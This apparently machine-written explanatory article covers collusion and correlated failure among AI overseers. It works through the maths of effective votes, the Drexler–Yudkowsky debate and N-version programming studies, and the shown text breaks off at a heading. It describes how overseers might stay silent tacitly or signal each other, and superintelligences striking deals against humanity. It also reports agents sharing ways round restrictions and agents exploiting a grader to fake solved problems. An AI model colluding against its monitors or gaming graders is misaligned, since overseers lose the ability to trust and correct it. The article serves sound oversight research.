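# Diversity and Collusion Among AI Overseers

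## Why use several AI overseers, and two ways they can fail together

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges, scores or monitors the output or actions of another AI system. Developers use overseers to grade answers during training, to compare models, and to check what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as by running commands on a computer) is about to do. They increasingly assign several overseers to one job, because a second may catch what the first missed. This works only if the overseers differ, and some methods for making them differ also give them new reasons or means to collude by not reporting problems.

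The use of AI to oversee AI grew because people cannot keep up with all the output that needs checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and that a model's mistakes get harder to find as the model improves. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR examined a swarm of agents that had taken part in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR's small team gave much of the reading to AI, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and still had doubts about whether the AI had reported truthfully on the agents.

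Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an overseer in everyday use. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action by Claude Code, a coding agent, before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one experiment, a vendor inserted a plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed about one in nine.

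An obvious remedy is to add overseers. Suppose a company runs an AI agent on its servers and has three overseers review every action before it takes effect. Any one of them can raise an alarm, which holds the action until a person has reviewed it. A violation gets through only if none of them raises an alarm. If each overseer misses one violation in ten, and the misses are independent, all three miss one in a thousand. Adding overseers also produces more false alarms, since any overseer's mistaken objection stops the work, but this may be worthwhile for dangerous actions. The company is the principal, the person or organisation that sets the overseers to work and is harmed when they fail.

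The figure of one in a thousand depends entirely on the misses having nothing to do with each other.

### Correlated failure and collusion

Suppose the agent copies the customer database to an outside server and labels the job a backup. All three overseers learned from similar text that backups are routine, so they all approve it. This is an example of correlated failure, in which overseers are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance. It can happen without any intent or contact between them.

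In a second version of the story, each overseer judges the transfer to be a violation, but none reports it. Perhaps the company retrains any overseer that raises an alarm when the others don't, so each is safe staying silent as long as the rest do. This is collusion, in which overseers, or an overseer and the system it checks, act together for a shared gain against the principal's interest. Some definitions are broader than others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the usual definition for human institutions, in which several actors coordinate in departing from the rules and gain at the expense of others.

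Both works separate explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where each party only responds to what the others do. The overseers in the story collude tacitly. If they slipped an agreed phrase into their reports to signal "let this one pass", the collusion would be explicit. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may blur for AI systems, whose communication can look very unlike ours, and that it is hard to attribute intent to simpler systems at all. A more usable test is whether the silence persists when the overseer no longer gains from it or its partners change. A blind spot will persist, but collusive silence should break down, perhaps only after some retraining.

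It is an open question whether overseers would collude unprompted, but AI agents have cooperated without being asked. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers and ways round their restrictions on a public wiki. The design of an oversight panel is also uncomfortably close to the conditions that favour collusion among firms. Idowu and colleagues list these as a small group that meets repeatedly and can observe one another's behaviour, clear mutual gains, high barriers to newcomers, and weak outside monitoring. A fixed panel of three overseers that reviews thousands of actions a day is small, meets constantly and admits no newcomers. The principal decides whether the overseers see each other's verdicts and whether they have anything to gain.

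The two failures look alike from outside. In both, the company sees three verdicts of "no violation", which is also what it sees when the action is harmless. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* notes that when overseers share blind spots, their correlated failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement to a human operator. Statistics on the verdicts do not show which failure occurred either. Hammond and colleagues note that two overseers' decisions can move together because the overseers communicate or because something common to both, such as the same training data, drives them. Idowu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove that a language model agent intended to coordinate rather than stumbled into a profitable pattern.

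Planted violations help detect a shared blind spot, but not collusion. An overseer that cannot recognise a disguised transfer will also miss a planted one, whether it works alone or in a panel. An overseer that colludes may report every planted violation when the company tests it alone, and stay silent only in the panel. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* describes collusion and cascading failure as population-level phenomena that methods built for single agents may not address. The diagnosis matters because a shared blind spot calls for an overseer with different blind spots, while collusion calls for changes to rewards, to contact between the overseers, or to which overseers serve together.

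### Diversity of model, training, inputs and goals

People who recommend diverse overseers can mean at least four things by it, and the four do not protect against the same failure.

Model diversity means that the overseers run on different underlying models, ideally from different families. It mainly protects against shared blind spots. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that its 21 judge configurations carried as much information as about 2.6 independent ones, and that a new model family added more than a new prompt. But using different providers guarantees little. The Gradient Institute observes that their models can still form a monoculture when their data and techniques are similar. The same problem occurs in hardware. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook for risk analysts describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in which the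 packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, a weakness they shared despite their different drives.

Diversity of training means starting from the same underlying model and varying the examples, feedback and random starting point used to train it further. This is easier than finding another model family, but the resulting overseers still share any gaps in what the underlying model learned.

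Overseers can differ in their inputs, meaning what each one reads. Rewording the instructions is the weakest way to vary inputs. Giving each overseer separate evidence can help much more. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) describes three judges that read one document as one monitor counted three times. In the running example, one overseer might read the agent's commands, another the network traffic, and the third the database's access log. A misleading "backup" label in the command would then fool only the overseer that relies on it.

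An overseer's goal is what it is rewarded for. One overseer might be rewarded for every confirmed violation, another for exposing violations that its colleagues let through. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to get harder as actors' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. In the three-overseer case, silence no longer benefits everyone once one overseer gains by breaking it. But rewarding an overseer for finding violations doesn't help if it cannot recognise them. Mixing goals therefore works against collusion but may not reduce correlated failure. Mixing models mainly works against correlated failure, and its effect on collusion can't be assumed in advance.

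### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlation costs. If k overseers make errors with the same variance, and every pair of error records has correlation r, then the average of their errors has a variance 1+(k−1)r times as large as it would have if they were independent. Dividing k by that factor gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent overseers that would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

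effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

With five overseers and r = 0.25, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the panel is worth 5/2 = 2.5 votes. It would be worth five votes if r were 0 and one if r were 1.

The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for samples whose members resemble one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to language models that act as judges and found that nine judges gave about two effective votes. As k grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At r = 0.25 the limit is four votes, and ten overseers count as 3.1 votes and twenty as 3.5.

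Asking one model the same question repeatedly reaches this ceiling almost immediately. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from a single model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised their worth from 1.116 independent ratings to 1.123.

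A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than the number of overseers suggests. The formula assumes that all pairs of overseers are about equally correlated, and it describes averages and votes better than it describes a rule where one alarm is enough. It also doesn't explain why the errors coincide. Measuring r requires cases with known answers, so if overseers collude only on live cases, the r that the principal measures on test cases won't reflect the collusion.

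### Error correlation is not the same as agreement

How often overseers disagree mostly reflects their accuracy, so it is a poor measure of their diversity. Suppose two overseers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so the overseers agree on 82% of cases even though their errors are uncorrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, uses the same formula to show that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases, while two who are each right 71.9% of the time agree on only about 60%.

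Overseers that disagree more can even have more correlated errors. Two overseers with 70% accuracy and a high error correlation of 0.5 disagree on 21% of cases, while the independent pair with 90% accuracy disagrees on 18%. A principal who picked the pair with more disagreement would get less accurate overseers and more shared mistakes.

Goel and colleagues describe a correction, known as error consistency. It takes the agreement actually observed, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and divides by the most that could remain:

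(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two overseers agree here when both are right or both are wrong. The result is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, and it equals r when the two overseers are equally accurate.

Honest disagreement also has a hard limit. Two overseers that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on at most 20%, and only if they never err on the same case. Independent errors already produce 18% disagreement, so rewarding overseers for disagreeing can raise the honest rate only slightly above that. Any further disagreement must be false dissent, in which an overseer gives a verdict against its own assessment to earn the reward.

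### What diversity gains, and how much collusion cancels it

Each of the three overseers misses about 10% of violations, close to the 11% in Anthropic's experiment. The other numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

The NRC handbook includes a simple model for backup equipment that can fail together, the beta factor model. It splits each component's failures into a part that is the component's own and a part with a shared cause, and it assumes that the shared cause takes out every component at once. Analysts usually prefer finer models that also count causes common to only two of three components, but the handbook allows the simple one where data are scarce, and here there are none. Write q for the miss rate of one overseer and β for the share of its misses that have a shared cause. All three then stay silent on a share of violations equal to

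βq + ((1−β)q)³

where the cubed term covers three separate misses that happen to coincide.

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Misses from the shared cause | Three separate misses at once | All three silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Half | 5% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| A tenth | 1% | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| None | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If half of the misses are shared, adding two overseers only cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.0%. Almost all the remaining misses come from the shared cause, so a fourth or fifth overseer of the same kind would barely help. If only a tenth of the misses are shared, the rate falls to 1.1%, even though no overseer is more accurate.

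Now suppose that making the overseers diverse also made collusion possible. The company might have trained them side by side and rewarded each for differing from the others, which would teach each one to predict the others and perhaps to signal to them. Let c be the share of violations on which the three stay silent by collusion. The total share that goes unreported is then c plus 1.1% of the remainder. If diversification raises c from zero to about 4%, the total returns to 5.0% and the company has gained nothing.

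The break-even point is roughly the fall in β times the miss rate, here 0.4 × 10% = 4%. With better overseers, less collusion is enough to cancel the benefit of diversity. If each missed only 2% of violations, collusive silence on 0.8% of violations would cancel the same reduction in shared causes. Counting violations may also understate the harm from collusion, because colluding overseers can choose to stay silent on the most serious violations, and an agent that knows when they will be silent can time its most serious violations to match. An agent that has discovered a shared blind spot can exploit it in the same way, so this problem is not limited to diverse panels.

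The company might not notice the exchange. In this example, when the shared part of the overseers' errors shrinks from a half to a tenth, the correlation between two overseers' errors falls from about 0.47 to 0.09, and the panel goes from 1.5 effective votes to 2.5. If the overseers don't collude on test cases, the company will measure this improvement, while on live cases the three still let one violation in twenty through.

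## Drexler's proposal to use rival AI systems as checks, and the replies

In the calculation above, making the overseers diverse also made collusion possible. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, instead expects diversity to disrupt collusion. His argument concerns superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people, but its conditions apply to any panel of overseers.

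Drexler wants to use superintelligent systems to work on problems such as AI safety without trusting any of them. They would serve as oracles, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for AI that answers questions but doesn't act on the world. One oracle might propose a plan, and others would search it for errors and traps. The usual objection is that untrustworthy critics would cover for an untrustworthy proposer. Drexler answered it in section 20 of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, revised the answer in a 2022 forum post, and republished it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. There he adds that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

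### Six conditions a designer can change

Drexler lists six circumstances that make collusion easier and pairs each with an opposite that a designer could choose. The 2019 list had five, and he later added communication. He assumes throughout that the designer controls what information reaches each system.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the second |
|---|---|---|
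| Few parties | Many parties | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposing jobs |
| Free communication | A few fixed channels | Components depend less on one another |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions, mostly out of view | A fixed model without memory gives stable results |
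| Common knowledge of the situation | Each party knows little beyond its task | Training can supply only what the task needs |

The last column matters to Drexler's case because it means developers would often want these arrangements anyway. In the running example, the company could restart every overseer from a saved state for each action. No overseer would then remember who kept quiet yesterday, so none could keep quiet in return.

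The first two conditions only work together. Suppose each overseer would go along with a cover-up nine times in ten, independently of the rest. If one objection is enough to stop the agent, the cover-up succeeds 73% of the time with three overseers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. If the company acts only when a majority objects, adding overseers helps the colluders, and their success rate rises from 97% with three overseers to 99.9% with nine. Drexler wrote in 2019 that the potential for collusion falls as the number of actors rises, but in later versions he wrote more cautiously that greater numbers "can" make it harder.

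The changes also have greater drawbacks than the table shows, at least for overseers that watch an agent at work, so Drexler's arrangement suits separate questions better than long sessions. An overseer without memory will miss a violation that the agent spreads over twenty harmless-looking steps. Overseers that cannot confer cannot combine their evidence, and one that knows little beyond its task may not recognise what it is looking at.

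### Why closing one route may not be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, worked through the problem earlier with a small game in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). Two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the interfering agent gains 1. In a single round, interfering is always the better choice, so neither agent should steal.

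Repetition changes this. The agents can settle into stealing every day and leaving each other alone. An agent that breaks the arrangement earns 2 points that day, one for its own cookie and one for interfering, and nothing afterwards if its partner then blocks every theft. An agent that keeps to it earns 1 point a day. If a point tomorrow is worth δ points today, the arrangement is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ)

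which is at least 2 whenever δ is at least one half. Without memory neither agent can punish a betrayal, and an agent that cares only about the current round has δ = 0. Either change closes this route.

Christiano also describes other ways agents might collude. Agents that meet only once could both steal if each could bind itself to interfere only when the other does. If they can't make binding promises but can observe each other's reasoning, an agent might achieve the same thing by changing its own beliefs or decision rules. Even without any contact, agents that know how the other thinks may work out that neither will interfere. Christiano wasn't sure whether this list was complete. He compares the designer's task to stopping a system that wants a cookie but can't quite jump high enough to reach it, because in both cases every possible tactic has to fail.

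### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that sufficiently capable systems would find a way to collude whatever the designer intended. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. His argument assumes that they would gain from a deal and could ensure that it was kept.

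Rival systems can gain by colluding because different goals are rarely opposite goals. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two systems values controlling the future at 1, the other's control at 0 and continued human control at 0.1. Removing the humans and tossing a coin for control is then worth 0.5 to each, five times what it has now. The coin toss would be worth nothing only if each system valued the other's control at -1, and competing for a reward does not create that kind of hostility. Christiano, who is much less pessimistic, similarly argues that two learners in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss, might both do better by changing the set-up of the game itself.

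To show how the systems could make the deal binding, Yudkowsky describes an AI that designs microscopic machinery and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, without needing to know what the checker wants. The checker approves the design if it can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. In a simpler variant, the designer hides in its work the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them, and the checker recognises it.

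Most of Drexler's conditions would not prevent the collusion in this example. The two systems have different goals, meet once and exchange nothing except the design, which the checker has to read anyway. People cannot join the deal because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. But the first version requires the systems to verify commitments, which Yudkowsky himself says human-level intelligences cannot do, so it gives little reason to expect overseers around that level to collude in this way.

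A later statement of the same view concentrates on rewards. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It compares the AIs to a city of sociopaths under the rule of a few children, who pay for reports of plots out of a treasure chest. The payments stop working once the sociopaths can take the chest. Put as a formula, an overseer that cares only about its own gain will report when

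r > s × g

where r is the reward for reporting, s the chance that collusion succeeds and g the overseer's share if it does. If the share is worth a thousand times the reward, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to make silence attractive. The website expects the temptation to peak when people are close to building a superintelligence that is loyal to them, because misaligned systems would never get another chance.

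Drexler's conditions mostly work by lowering s, while Yudkowsky and Soares point to the growth of g. Nobody has shown whether s would fall faster than g would grow. The website claims that AIs smart enough to matter would "likely" collude, which is weaker than the claim Drexler set out to refute, that collusion is inevitable. The website also raises a practical difficulty for any principal, who needs an overseer smart enough to see through the other system's tricks but not so smart that it becomes a threat itself.

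### Copies of one model

Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, raised a separate objection with Drexler in 2022. He thought that copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Copies could collude without being superintelligent or striking a bargain. If training gave them a goal about the state of the world, an outcome that suits one copy suits them all. A copy can also predict the others from its own reasoning. If it expects them to do whatever it does, it chooses between all of them reporting and all of them staying silent, and never considers reporting alone.

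This argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the copies want the same outcome. Copies that each want reward for themselves have the same motive to betray one another as strangers do. The second is that each copy treats its own choice as settling what the others choose. Whether it does depends on its decision theory, the rule an agent uses to connect its choices to their results. Jermyn would have worried less if designers knew how to build a system that treats its copy as a different agent.

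In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler accepts that copies "collude" in a trivial sense whenever they give the same deceptive answer to the same question, so for some purposes a designer should count them as one source. But he argues that several constraints still work on them. Copies that cannot communicate cannot coordinate on anything that only one of them has learned, and copies without a shared clock cannot time their actions together. A tester can also restart a copy from a saved state and try many variations of the same situation, which makes some kinds of deception unwise.

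Drexler's main answer is to use systems that aren't copies, since critics, testers and auditors have different jobs from the systems they check. He writes that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment." People struggle to give even one AI the goals they intend, so two AIs with different training are unlikely to end up with the same goals by accident. This is a good answer to Jermyn but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky, whose staple-maker and paperclip-maker already share no goals.

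A Google DeepMind experiment gives some evidence on whether copies cover for one another. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that DeepMind set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent discovered a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Sixty-two agents never noticed. Of the 38 that did, 14 used the trick, five after some hesitation, and 24 refused and objected, for instance by warning other agents, posting public complaints or filing bug reports.

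So copies of a current model don't reliably stay silent about each other. The result is weaker evidence about copies with a shared interest in silence, because these agents were competing. Each problem left the pool once a cheat claimed it, which gave honest agents a reason to complain. The instructions also forbade cheating, and at least one objector suspected that the exercise was a test. The objections had no effect, because nobody was watching the feedback channel and the agents couldn't remove a false proof. Drexler's second condition, that a single defector ruins the collusion, depends on someone acting on what the defector reports.

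### What each side has shown

Drexler argued that if his opponents claim that all groups of superintelligent systems would collude, a single arrangement that prevents collusion would refute them, and describing another that fails wouldn't help their case. He told Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem." Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof, and agreed that some possible group of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector. Jermyn found Drexler's standard unhelpful because developers have to choose between approaches based on how likely each is to work.

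Drexler is right that nobody has proved collusion inevitable, but he hasn't shown what he claims in the title of section 20 of his report, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided". He gives plausible conditions for avoiding collusion but doesn't demonstrate any arrangement that withstands systems trying to defeat it.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what use they would be against later, stronger ones. Drexler answered that weaker systems could still excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and mock attacks, and so help build defences in advance. Yudkowsky would rather have a single AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, because AIs that spy on one another have to become good at thinking about minds and deception.

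Drexler's 2025 restatement gives people a larger part. Competing AI systems propose and criticise plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other competing systems, specialised agents carry them out, and overseers report back to people. He asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligence. In January 2026, Import AI covered his continuing effort to present AI as an ecology that institutions have to direct, rather than as a single system.

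### Incentives, capability and experiments

Several of the disputed premises concern incentives: whether a reward for reporting can outweigh a share of the gains from collusion, whether critics and proposers have opposing goals, and whether copies of a system have the same goals. Researchers can test all three on current systems by varying the rewards and the make-up of a panel. Experiments with mixed groups of pricing agents come close to such tests, and researchers use formal models of collusion to calculate how large the rewards would have to be.

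Christiano adds a premise about how training creates incentives. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model in small steps towards whatever would have scored better on the case in front of it. What the other systems did in that case is taken as given. Write B₁, B₂, … for the cases, f₁, f₂, … for the successive versions of the model, and ℓ for the loss, a score that is lower for better responses. For problems of a well-behaved (convex) shape, every fixed alternative f′ satisfies

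Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + regret

where the regret grows more slowly than the number of cases. If reporting scores better than silence, a model that kept silent would fall steadily behind an alternative that reported, so training should remove the silence. An overseer produced in this way would report even if doing so left it worse off later.

This is the best argument in the exchange that ordinary training works against collusion, but it has gaps. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano allows that it might produce a model that reasons its way to collusion. He also wouldn't rely on the argument for several agents with long-term goals, which he would expect to pursue some combination of those goals. And the guarantee covers only cases the trainer can score, so training doesn't penalize an overseer for ignoring a violation that nobody discovers.

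Both arguments also make assumptions about capability. Yudkowsky's deal requires systems that can verify each other's commitments, and Drexler's conditions require designers who can keep information from passing between systems. That kind of security failed in one deployment, where the OpenAI agents with the wiki message board were only supposed to read the internet but posted to the board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). A designer could isolate an overseer far more strictly.

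Experiments on present systems provide less evidence about whether superintelligent systems would collude. If today's overseers colluded despite different training, no memory and no direct contact, that would be strong evidence against Drexler's proposal. If they didn't, Yudkowsky could reply that he never expected them to be able to yet. Drexler argues that a superintelligence able to infer that others like it exist could also infer that some are unlike it and have the job of exposing it, so it would see that collusion was risky. Greater capability would then help colluders coordinate and help critics catch them, and neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky offers a way to measure which effect is larger.

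## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Nobody can yet test whether superintelligent overseers would collude, but engineers have studied correlated failure in ordinary programs since the 1980s. These programs have no motives, so collusion cannot explain why they fail on the same inputs. The experiments therefore show how separate development alone affects shared failure.

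N-version programming aims to make software reliable by having separate teams each write a version of the same program from one specification, the document that states what the program must do. All the versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority's answer as correct. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in 1978, adapting it from hardware, where engineers install spare components in case one fails. Copies of a program all have the same bugs, so spare copies don't protect against them. The method therefore relies on different teams making different mistakes.

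If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a thousand, independently of each other, a majority of them will be wrong on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates of using multiple versions concluded that developers could test each version less, and one suggested buying programs by mail from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, Airbus had two separately written programs controlling the slats and flaps on the A310's wings. Swedish State Railways ran two in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

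### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 yes-or-no results.

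The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

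The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 commentary, calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. The common faults that the researchers examined all involved versions from both universities, so shared teaching at one university doesn't explain the excess.

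Four students made the mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. This made one version fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of those same inputs.

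Programs with quite different faults also failed together. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describes faults in unrelated parts of two programs that caused failures on the same inputs. Reading the code for matching mistakes would have missed these cases, which appear only in the record of which inputs each version failed on.

Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for single versions to 0.00004 for majority votes of three. But as *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out, some of those groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

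Avizienis and several former students argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that these critics had never tested their own programs for independence. A NASA study of 20 versions, developed with a process close to the one the critics favoured, also found that failures were not independent. Another critic objected that two versions with different wrong answers don't form a majority, so the voter can detect a problem. Overseers that answer yes or no lack this protection, because any two that are wrong on the same question give the same answer.

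### Why separate authors are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why programs can fail together even when their authors work entirely separately. Write θ(x) for the difficulty of an input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

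P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the extra joint failure that arises because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Suppose versions fail half the time on a tenth of inputs and 1% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5.9%. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.059² = 0.35% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 2.5% of inputs, about seven times as many.

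When the first version fails, there is an 85% chance that the input came from the hard tenth, so the chance that the second version also fails rises from 5.9% to 43%. The two versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, even when failure rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee work through a case in which single versions fail on two inputs in ten thousand. A vote of five versions lowers that failure rate about a hundredfold, but would lower it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Reaching one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

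How much extra versions help also depends on the voting rule. In the example above, a majority of three is wrong on 5.0% of inputs, hardly better than the 5.9% for one version, because the majority is still wrong half the time on the hard inputs. All three fail together on only 1.3%. If a single alarm is enough to stop an agent, adding overseers keeps helping, and five would all fail together on only 0.3% of inputs. This is more hopeful than the beta factor model, where a shared cause makes every overseer fail at once. Under majority voting, more versions can make things worse. On an input that 60% of versions get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%.

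These averages assume that hard inputs occur at their usual rate. If an agent confined its violations to hard inputs, two overseers like the versions in the example would both miss a quarter of those violations.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, for instance in different programming languages or with different testing routines. Each method now has its own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

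P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose versions written with method A often fail on one tenth of inputs and versions written with method B often fail on a different tenth, with the same failure rates as before. Each version still fails on 5.9% of inputs. But when an input is hard for one version, the other has only a 1% chance of failing on it, so a version from each method would fail together on 0.11% of inputs, compared with 0.35% if their failures were independent and 2.5% if the same tenth were hard for both.

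A developer can't use the theory to find out which methods have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating the difficulty of even one input would take many separately written programs. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate methods in certain systems that need only one working version, but found no simple rule for two-out-of-three votes. Testing further complicates the choice of methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to overseers if their developer corrects them all on the same test cases.

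The model also applies to overseers, which check work instead of producing it. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* shows that many of these results have counterparts when developers use several techniques to look for faults in one program. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the formula to an AI that writes code and another that checks it. The two difficulties are then the chance that the builder introduces a flaw and the chance that the checker misses it.

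Ghanem also proposes a practical test, which divides the rate at which the checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. A ratio above 1 means the two share blind spots. If a builder and a checker both struggled with the same tenth of cases, as in the first example, the ratio would be about 7. Ghanem expects high ratios from AIs that share training data and model families, but presents this as a hypothesis for the full cycle of building, defending and attacking software.

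### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, partly because writing a program three times costs about three times as much as writing it once. AI has removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models in total, and asked each model to write one version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed a 200-test screening and were then tested on a million random inputs.

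| Result on a million inputs | Knight and Leveson, students | Ron and colleagues, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures, single version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Inputs where two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', but voting improved them only threefold because their failures overlapped too closely. The 21 versions that failed at all form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those pairs, the two versions came from different agent systems.

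Many of the shared failures had the same cause. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions computed the circle that passes through all three instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the first circle is far larger than the second.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions, 11,844 had no failures, but 10,296 of these contained at least two flawless versions, which guaranteed a correct majority. Of the 7,000 groups without two flawless versions, about 22% had no failures. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as a typical faulty version on its own.

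Much of the fall in the average from 387 to 131 also came from one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Any two better versions could outvote it when it made a mistake they didn't share. Voting removed unusual errors but mostly left the common one in place.

### Measuring the gain against independence

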